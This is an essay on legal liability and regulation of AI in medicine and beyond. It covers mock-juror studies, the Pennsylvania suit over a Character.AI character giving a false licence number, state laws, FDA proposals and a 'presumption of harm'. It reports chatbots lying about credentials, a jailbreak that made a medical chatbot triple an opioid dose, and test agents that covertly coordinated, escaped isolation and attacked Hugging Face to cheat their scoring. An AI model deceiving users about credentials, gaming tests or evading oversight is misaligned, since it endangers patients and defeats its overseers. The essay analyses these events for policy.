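Juries have not yet decided many cases about doctors who use AI, so researchers have run experiments with mock jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. The AI recommended standard care in some versions and unusual care in others, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

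Doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care fared best, but those who rejected its unusual advice and gave standard care were not similarly protected. A doctor could therefore do what the profession expects and still look worse because the AI had suggested something else.

For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed.

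| What the AI did | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The AI's finding made the mistake look worse, partly because participants did not know how often the AI raised false alarms. Participants who were told this rate were more lenient.

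The participants read short summaries online, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses, deliberate and receive instructions to judge the doctor by the profession's customs. But radiologists who expect jurors to respond as the participants did have a reason to order further tests whenever the AI flags something, even when they are fairly sure it is wrong. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed and the AI flags ten of the 100, at least nine patients will undergo tests they didn't need.

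### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The person shields the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver in a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who according to investigators had been streaming a television show on her phone. They did not charge Uber, which had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

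The driver was plainly inattentive, but people who monitor a system that is nearly always right tend to become so, even if they are experts. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of their grades were correct, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for the least experienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced.

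Relying on AI may also weaken the skills a doctor needs to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

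Suppose a hospital doctor signs 10,000 discharge letters a year that an AI has drafted, and 1% contain a dangerous mistake. If the doctor catches 80 of the 100 mistakes, 20 reach patients. The developer then improves the software, and the share of letters with a dangerous mistake falls to 0.1%. Dangerous mistakes now come up about once every five weeks, so the doctor loses concentration and catches only two of the ten. The hospital is safer, because eight mistakes reach patients instead of 20. But the doctor's checking now prevents two mistakes a year instead of 80, and the doctor is still responsible for the eight that got through.

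This seems a good reason to hold hospitals responsible too, since they choose the software and decide how many letters a doctor must sign each day. It is a weaker reason to excuse doctors altogether, because a doctor who expected no consequences might not read the letters.

### The RISE Act's bargain

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over mistakes their products make when doctors, lawyers and other "learned professionals" use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card describing how they tested the model and how well it performed. They would also have to tell professional users about known failures and keep this information up to date. Developers who acted recklessly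 or lied would lose the protection.

The bill resembles an existing rule for medicines. In most states, a drug company meets its duty to warn about side effects by warning the doctor, who can weigh them for each patient. Similarly, doctors could choose AI tools more sensibly if developers had to disclose how often the tools fail. Hospitals now may know little about the model inside a product they buy.

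But the FDA has reviewed a drug before any doctor prescribes it, and the manufacturer remains liable if a batch is contaminated. The RISE Act would not require anyone to approve the AI. Suppose a developer discloses that its software gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. A doctor checks one of its letters with reasonable care but misses the error, and the patient is injured. Because the doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune, the patient would probably get nothing, unless the hospital or the company that sold the hospital the software was at fault.

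The bill also puts the cost on people who can't do much to reduce the risk. Doctors can read a letter more slowly, but only the developer can make its model less likely to write the wrong dose. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would not protect developers when members of the public use a chatbot without a professional.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

In spring 2026 an investigator for the state of Pennsylvania opened a free account on Character.AI, a website where users create and talk to fictional characters. He searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), he told Emilie he felt sad, empty and tired, and she mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. She claimed to have studied at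 Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

On 1 May Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, for practising medicine without a licence. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, claiming to be a licensed doctor is itself unlawful practice. The board does not have to show that anyone was hurt. If it wins, the court must forbid the company from practising "unless and until" it holds a licence. But only a person with medical training can qualify for one, so for an AI company the requirement amounts to a ban.

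The company did not comment on the lawsuit itself. A spokesperson told NPR that users create the characters, that they are fictional, and that a disclaimer in every chat tells people to treat what they say as fiction, according to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026). A chatbot that asks users about their symptoms and then gives them a licence number is different from an actor playing a doctor on television, whom nobody could sue for the role. The law firm McDermott's *Character flaw* argues that disclaimers alone may not protect a company whose product behaves as if they weren't there. It adds that nearly every state has a similar licensing law, so other states could bring similar cases.

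The company might also argue, as it did in the lawsuit over the death of Megan Garcia's son, that the Constitution protects what its characters say as free speech. The judge in that case wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and the settlement left the question open (Moen 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). The argument seems weaker for a false licence number than for general talk about sadness, because states have long punished people who lie about their credentials.

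Other sites have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the state's test on popular role-playing chatbots, and characters on five sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. One, on Replika, at first refused to give medical advice, but gave a number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

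Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and no court is known to have decided whether Emilie practised medicine. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a state's efforts to enforce its safety laws. The planned sale of the chatbots is a more practical problem, because an order against the old company might not automatically bind the buyer. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

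Forty attorneys general have intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). They want any buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers, among other conditions listed in *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They had been negotiating safety terms with the company before it went bankrupt, but failed to reach an agreement.

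Lawyers' monopoly on practising law has led to similar disputes. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Her earlier lawyer had told her that the settlement was final. If the allegation is true, the chatbot's mistake misled the woman and cost the insurer money.

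### What the new state laws forbid

Pennsylvania relied on a law written for human impostors. Other states have passed laws specifically about AI, some forbidding the false claim and others the service itself.

| State law | Main rule |
|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | AI products may not use titles or wording that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the care |
| Utah, 2025 | Mental health chatbots must tell users that they are AI, and companies may not sell users' personal health information |
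| Nevada, 2025 | Companies may not offer AI that provides mental health care, or claim that it can |
| Illinois, 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI do it for them |

Illinois's law is the most detailed. A therapist may use AI to schedule appointments or, with the client's written consent, to take notes on a recorded session. The therapist may not let AI talk to clients as a therapist would, make treatment decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. The penalty for a violation can reach $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

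Bans of this kind have spread beyond Illinois and Nevada to Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

Supporters can point to Tessa, a chatbot that an American eating disorders charity withdrew from its website in 2023 after users reported that it had given them advice on losing weight. On the other side, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a purpose-built therapy chatbot, by giving 210 adults either four weeks with it or a place on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in users with anxiety, considerably more than on the waiting list. The researchers read the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong, so the trial supports supervised chatbots more than unsupervised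 ones.

The Illinois ban may also push people towards worse products. Ash, an app designed for therapy, stopped serving people in the state. A lonely person there can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot, as long as its developer doesn't sell it as therapy. The law therefore most restricts companies that openly offer treatment, which are also the ones a regulator could most easily ask for a clinical trial.

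### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone further than any other state in letting AI act as a professional. Its AI office can suspend state rules for a company that agrees to conditions and monitoring. In January 2026 it used this power to let the start-up Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI for $4 each.

The patient answers the AI's questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The AI then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a human doctor. It may renew about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions, but cannot start a new treatment or renew addictive drugs such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, then review only a sample. Doctronic also had to insure the AI against malpractice, so an injured patient would have somebody to claim against.

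If doctors found no serious mistakes in the first 250 renewals of a drug class, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate of such mistakes was below about 1.2%. A rate that high would be poor for a blood thinner, so later monitoring matters more than the initial check.

Doctronic's main evidence at the launch was its own comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, and a doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong. Two months later, the security company Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of the opioid OxyContin. The Utah system can't renew OxyContin and has extra safeguards, so the result is a warning about the underlying technology but doesn't prove that the trial is unsafe.

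To judge the trial, Utah would have to compare patients who used the AI with similar patients who did not, and count how many in each group were harmed by a wrong renewal and how many by running out of medicine. People who cannot get an appointment often stop taking drugs for blood pressure or diabetes, which can be more dangerous than an imperfect check before a renewal.

### Examining AI like a doctor

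Companies usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but a chatbot has too many of both to sample this way. The FDA has yet to authorise a device that uses generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on another way to test such devices, inspired by how professional bodies assess doctors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes two stages. A company would first run its device through standard tests without patients, roughly as a medical student sits exams. It would then confirm that the device performs as well in clinical use as the tests suggested.

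The FDA would judge the finished product as patients or doctors would use it, not the general-purpose model inside. The hospital's discharge-letter software would have to pass with its own instructions, safeguards and screens, even if the same model had already passed in another product. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) also raises the possibility of using "device master files", which let a company give the FDA confidential information that its customers may rely on without seeing. A model developer could use such a file to explain its training methods to the agency without revealing them to the software company.

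The FDA's strictness would depend on how much a device does by itself and how much harm a mistake could cause. A program that calculates a patient's risk of heart disease is at the low end of the first scale. One that prescribes medicine, as Doctronic's does, is at the high end, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that products for patients might face stricter rules than products for doctors because patients are less likely to notice a mistake.

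The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful products to patients years earlier, but it would rely on monitoring after sale, where the agency has traditionally been weakest.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explicitly leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October.

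In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Bressman, Shachar and colleagues argue for going beyond better tests and giving AI systems something like a doctor's licence. Each part of a human licence has a rough equivalent for AI.

| For a doctor | For an AI system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Medical school and exams | Tests on realistic cases | A model may have seen similar questions in training |
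| Years of supervised practice | A period when doctors approve each decision | Supervisors may come to trust it too easily |
| A defined scope of practice | A list of permitted tasks | A general-purpose model can attempt almost anything |
| Periodic renewal | New tests after important updates | Developers update models often |
| Discipline by a board | Suspension, and penalties for the company | Every patient loses the service at once |

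An exam is a reasonable test of a human because someone who can answer hard questions about medicine can nearly always do easier things, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood. An AI model may pass the exam and still fail at the easier things. And while a doctor who is wrong about a drug might harm some of the few thousand patients in one practice, a licensed AI that makes the same mistake could harm patients in every clinic that uses it.

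Medical boards make doctors careful by threatening them with the loss of their careers. An AI system has no career to lose, so somebody else would have to answer for it. Its licence would need to name a company that had promised to pay for injuries, report failures and take the system offline on demand. Federal law would also have to change before an AI could prescribe across the country. The Healthy Technology Act, a House bill from January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it, but the bill has not passed.

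### People who would otherwise get no help

Strict rules protect people from bad advice but can also leave them without any. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. More than 120 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health professionals.

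Whether a chatbot helps depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose that, among 100 people who need urgent treatment, a doctor would recognise the emergency in 90, a chatbot would get 80 of them to hospital, and 50 would go without any advice. If a share *d* of them would otherwise have seen a doctor, the number of extra people who get treatment because of the chatbot is

30 × (1 − *d*) − 10 × *d* = 30 − 40*d*.

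The chatbot does more good than harm as long as *d* is below 75%. Banning it would lead to more deaths in a town with no doctor, but allowing it might lead to more deaths in a city where nearly everyone can see a doctor.

The evidence suggests that members of the public use such advice poorly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and where they should go for help. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and chose the right kind of care no more often than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users often left out important symptoms, or got a mixture of good and bad suggestions and picked the wrong one.

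The models in the trial already had enough medical knowledge but failed in the conversation, which medical exams don't test. They dated from 2024, and later models are far more capable and may be better at asking questions. But a new model could do much better on exams without doing better in conversation.

AI seems to help more reliably when a clinician uses it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Reviewers found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. Many of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, so AI may let such staff safely treat patients who would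 otherwise wait for a doctor or see nobody.

Rules against false credentials don't deprive these patients of help, because a chatbot can explain a symptom or an eviction notice without pretending to be a doctor or a lawyer. Bans on the service itself are harder to justify where professionals are scarce. Allowing it only for particular tasks, as in Utah, would at least show whether the fears behind the bans are right. A man in Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's health advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. People who went to hospital in time because a chatbot persuaded them have no reason to sue, so court records will make the technology look worse than it is.

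## Is a presumption of harm justified for general-purpose AI?

Illinois forbids AI therapy whether or not a particular chatbot works, whereas Utah lets one company's AI renew prescriptions while doctors watch for mistakes. The two states disagree about what a company should have to prove before people may use its product. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed a general answer closer to the Illinois approach.

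### Unlawful until justified

Policymakers now tend to assume that companies use AI legally, and investigate only when they suspect otherwise. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, propose the reverse, "unlawfulness by default". A developer would first assess the risks of its system. If the system were high-risk, the developer could not sell it until a strict regulator, such as a data protection authority, approved it.

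In a later article, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), Malgieri and Pasquale adopt the EU's definition of high-risk AI. But they criticize the EU's draft rules for treating chatbots and deepfakes as lower-risk, and in places they would apply their principles to every AI system. The regulator could start with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people.

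To get a licence, a company would have to demonstrate five things. Malgieri and Pasquale explain them mainly through the principles of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. For software that ranks job applicants, the five requirements might mean the following.

| Requirement | What the company might have to show |
|---|---|
| Security | Attackers cannot steal applicants' data or tamper with the rankings |
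| Non-discrimination | Equally good applicants get similar rankings whatever their sex or ethnicity |
| Accuracy | The data are correct, and people the software ranks highly do the job better |
| Appropriateness | The software ignores irrelevant information, such as whether an applicant might take maternity leave |
| Correctability | Applicants can challenge a ranking, and the company can put mistakes right |

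Their first reason is that regulators are badly outmatched. Companies have more money and expertise, and may treat fines as a cost of doing business. Their systems are also hard to inspect. Ordinary people can't protect themselves either, because people with jobs and families don't have time to find out which of thousands of companies have used AI to judge them.

They also point out that a ban imposed after a product's release can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, and some users who had become attached to it were distressed. Checking the product before release would have avoided a choice between leaving a harmful chatbot in use and taking it away from people who depended on it.

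### Precaution has risks of its own

Unlawfulness by default is a strong form of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should sometimes act against a danger before scientists have proved it. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed only that uncertainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and campaigners, went further and put the burden of proof on those proposing a risky activity.

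The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because doing nothing, regulating and banning all carry risks, so the principle would forbid all of them. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some dangers more readily than others. For example, it is easier to picture a rogue AI system than a hospital that suffers a cyberattack because it had no access to an AI tool that could have found the flaw in its software.

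For example, after the Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel, so electricity prices rose and people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher prices led to at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities over four years.

Sunstein's objection is weaker against a presumption that applies only to the worst dangers, because he supports special precautions against catastrophes, provided that governments also consider the downsides of those precautions.

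### When should a regulator presume harm?

A simple rule can take account of both kinds of mistake. Let *B* be the benefit people lose if a regulator holds back a safe system, *H* the loss if it allows a harmful one, and *p* the probability that the system is harmful. Releasing the system has an expected cost of *pH*. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, because people lose the benefit only if the system was safe. Holding it back is therefore better when

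*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose a safe system would be worth $1 billion.

| Loss from a harmful system | Presume harm if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | 83% |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $50 billion | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% |

So a presumption of harm can make sense even when a system is probably safe. Criminal courts use similar reasoning to justify the opposite presumption. They presume innocence and require strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

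The rule treats a delay like a permanent ban. If testing a model for a few months would cost $0.1 billion in lost benefits and show whether the model is dangerous, the threshold probability for a $50 billion loss falls from 2% to 0.2%. Waiting is attractive when a regulator can approve a safe model later but nobody can undo the harm from a dangerous one. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example to a patient who dies before a useful medical tool arrives.

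Real tests also make mistakes. Suppose two of every 100 models are harmful, and a test catches 80% of the harmful ones but fails 10% of the safe ones. On average, the regulator would block 9.8 safe models and let through 0.4 harmful ones per 100 tested.

| Policy for 100 models | Total loss if a harmful model costs $50 billion | Total loss if it costs $0.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Release all of them | $100 billion | $0.4 billion |
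| Hold all of them back | $98 billion | $98 billion |
| Release those that pass the test | $29.8 billion | $9.9 billion |

The same imperfect test prevents about 70% of the losses when the stakes are high but makes the losses about 25 times larger when the stakes are low.

A more basic problem is that the rule adds up gains and losses without considering who bears them. Suppose the CV-ranking software would save employers $1 billion but, if biased, would cost 10,000 applicants $20,000 each in wages, or $200 million in total. The rule would allow the software even if it had an 80% chance of being biased, whereas Malgieri and Pasquale would not. In *Automaticamente illegali*, the philosopher Daniela Tafani (2022) reads their proposal as resting on the priority of individual rights. On that view, an employer's savings cannot make up for discrimination against an applicant.

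The rights argument supports a presumption of harm for software that makes decisions about people. For risks such as power grid failures and pandemics, the case for a presumption depends much more on *p*, and nobody has a reliable estimate of *p* for a frontier model. The available evidence is recent and conflicting.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

The best evidence for presuming harm is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat.

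No person told the agents to attack another company, so the break-in shows that a capable model can cause harm without a malicious user. This weakens the claim that danger comes only from how people use a model.

But the break-in doesn't show how the models on sale behave. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

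OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Even that reduction might not be enough. If one agent in 50 would attack an outside system without those protections, a 100-fold reduction would leave one in 5,000, and a million agents running similar tasks would still carry out about 200 attacks.

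OpenAI found afterwards that its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning, one of the protections it had left out, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. These failures are evidence about how the company ran its tests as much as about the model.

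METR's investigation had limits as well. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The researchers did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

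Other disclosures suggest that it was. In September OpenAI described six more incidents, the first under a new reporting policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four that involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

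Anthropic has admitted that its models also escaped a test environment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

These cases make it hard to blame a single faulty model or careless company. But they are not enough to estimate *p*, because the companies have not published how many agents did similar work without incident. Nineteen incidents would be alarming among 1,000 agents and much less so among 100 million.

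American transparency laws don't fill this gap. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the laws passed so far would not cover these events. A presumption of harm would give developers a reason to reveal the missing figures, because they would need those figures to get a model released. That is a good argument for the presumption even if most models turn out to be safe.

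### A trial with biology novices

The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming, at least for older models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety filters off. The others had only the internet.

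| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

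This is not proof of safety. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, because so few people finished. The participants using AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. A trained biologist might get more out of the same models, because an expert can recognise a bad answer.

Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the trial can't settle whether a regulator should presume that current ones are dangerous. It is more useful as a warning about relying on written tests. The models had done very well on written biology questions, so a regulator who relied on those questions would probably have overestimated how much the models helped beginners in a laboratory. A presumption that a developer could rebut only with a written exam might therefore hold back models that add little danger.

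### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

Excessive caution might also cause harm. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million miles driven by its driverless taxis through June 2026 and found that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that figure is right, keeping the taxis off city streets means more injuries.

The effect on deaths is less certain. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a firm comparison. Waymo also did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result.

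Delaying driverless cars until they are nearly perfect could lead to many avoidable deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, simulated a range of possible futures. In most of them, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In some, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

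But Waymo's record is also partly a success for regulation. California required permits for testing and then for carrying passengers, and Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. Arizona required much less, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. San Francisco is a harder place to drive, so the permits explain only part of the delay there.

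Driving is also easier to regulate than general-purpose AI. A car has one main job, its performance can be compared with that of human drivers, and crashes are easy to count. When several Waymo cars entered a closed construction area in November 2026, California barred them from freeways but let them continue on city streets. A regulator could not separate a chatbot's permitted and prohibited uses so clearly. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that delay can be harmful, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a frontier model is safe.

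### Does the danger lie in the model or its use?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model usually lacks the information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A shop and a fraudster could ask for the same persuasive email, and the harm comes from the link the fraudster adds later. Presuming that the model is dangerous would burden the shop without reliably stopping the fraudster, who can produce the email by other means.

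Malgieri and Pasquale partly agree, because they would license particular uses of AI. In one of their examples, a study used machine learning to detect tiny tremors in the mouse movements of people who had searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. A health service could get a licence to use this finding for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to discriminate against people who might be ill could not.

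The break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for both sides. A regulator would have needed to consider the model together with its tools, its instructions and the computers it could reach. OpenAI was using the agents for a legitimate safety test, so their intended use would not have revealed the danger, and a review of the model alone would have missed the effect of the safeguards.

### Can a developer rebut a presumption about every use?

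A company that sells CV-ranking software can test it on job applications, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. Suppose a model is safe for 1,000 uses and must pass a separate test for each one. If each test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of passing all of them is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With ten uses, the chance is about 90%.

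A presumption that covered every use would therefore amount to a ban. Supporters can reply that a presumption doesn't have to be so broad. The EU has already enacted narrower presumptions, one based on capabilities and the other on areas of use. The break-in suggests a third, based on the setting in which a model runs.

| What the regulator presumes | What could rebut it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
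| A model above a certain capability could carry out serious cyberattacks | Tests showing that it can't, or that its safeguards withstand expert attack | Abilities that appear only when somebody adds better tools |
| Software for ranking job applicants discriminates | Results for that product on realistic applications | An ordinary chatbot that an employer uses for ranking |
| Agents running with reduced safeguards could escape | An outside inspection of how the company isolates and monitors them | Everyday harm from products already on sale |

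Each of these gives the developer a question it can realistically answer. Even together, they would leave many uses under ordinary law, including most of what people ask chatbots. That seems acceptable where the possible loss is small, because the decision rule then requires a high probability of harm.

A capability presumption is the hardest of the three to rebut, because testers can miss an ability that the model has. A regulator would have to decide how much testing is enough, for instance by requiring a skilled team to spend a fixed number of weeks trying to make the model attack a realistic target. The developer would then know what it had to do to rebut the presumption, though some dangerous models would pass the test.

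### Would a licence restrict free speech?

A chatbot mainly produces words, and American courts are suspicious of any law that requires permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled that the censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film, and that a court must review the decision quickly. A presumption of harm would instead put the burden of proof on the AI developer.

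Software can count as speech too. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program but needed an export licence. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a final decision.

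It is less clear whose speech a chatbot's answer would be. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the Constitution should often protect such answers, partly because users have a right to receive information. Megan Garcia's lawsuit ended without resolving this question, and no higher court has ruled on it.

Malgieri and Pasquale reply that the law already restricts how people use and share many kinds of information. American credit scores may not use race or sex, and nobody may publish other people's bank account numbers. They compare an AI licence to a parade permit, which protects public order without judging the marchers' message. They also cite a 2021 ruling against Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that claimed a constitutional right to collect and analyse people's photographs. The Illinois judge applied only a moderately strict test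 to the state's privacy law because it did not favour any viewpoint.

The reply works well for software that scores people or recognises faces, but is much weaker for a chatbot that discusses politics. If the developer had to prove that the chatbot was not "unfair" or "manipulative" before anyone could use it, officials could block answers they disliked. China's review of chatbots, which tests heavily for forbidden political content, shows that this worry is realistic.

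A presumption about hacking would be easier to defend in court, because breaking into a computer is an act rather than an opinion. Instructions for making a dangerous virus fall in between. A regulator could reduce the legal risk by testing only for narrowly defined abilities, ignoring political views, and letting developers challenge a refusal in court quickly. European countries give governments more room to restrict speech, so the free-speech objection matters less there.

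### Gates or resilience?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, which directly challenges the decision rule. They prefer measures that would help whether or not the worst predictions come true, such as repairing software faster, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

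They also think that restricting powerful models could make society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to offer them, a flaw in one model could affect everybody who relies on it. Defenders would have less practice with the technology and would be unprepared if the restrictions failed. Licensing also brings the familiar risks of delay and large companies shaping the rules to suit themselves.

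Suppose that AI-assisted hacking would cause $10 billion of damage a year. If a regulator blocks a model and a foreign developer releases an equally capable one six months later, the block prevents at most $5 billion of damage in total. If better security halves the damage from every model, it prevents $5 billion each year, which makes resilience the better investment on these figures.

But resilience takes time to build, and defenders may not have much. In the break-in, the agents used previously unknown flaws and went from their first successful attack on Hugging Face's servers to broad control of its systems within about a day. Some harms also have no good defence. People can restore a damaged database from a backup, but may not be able to produce a vaccine before a new virus spreads.

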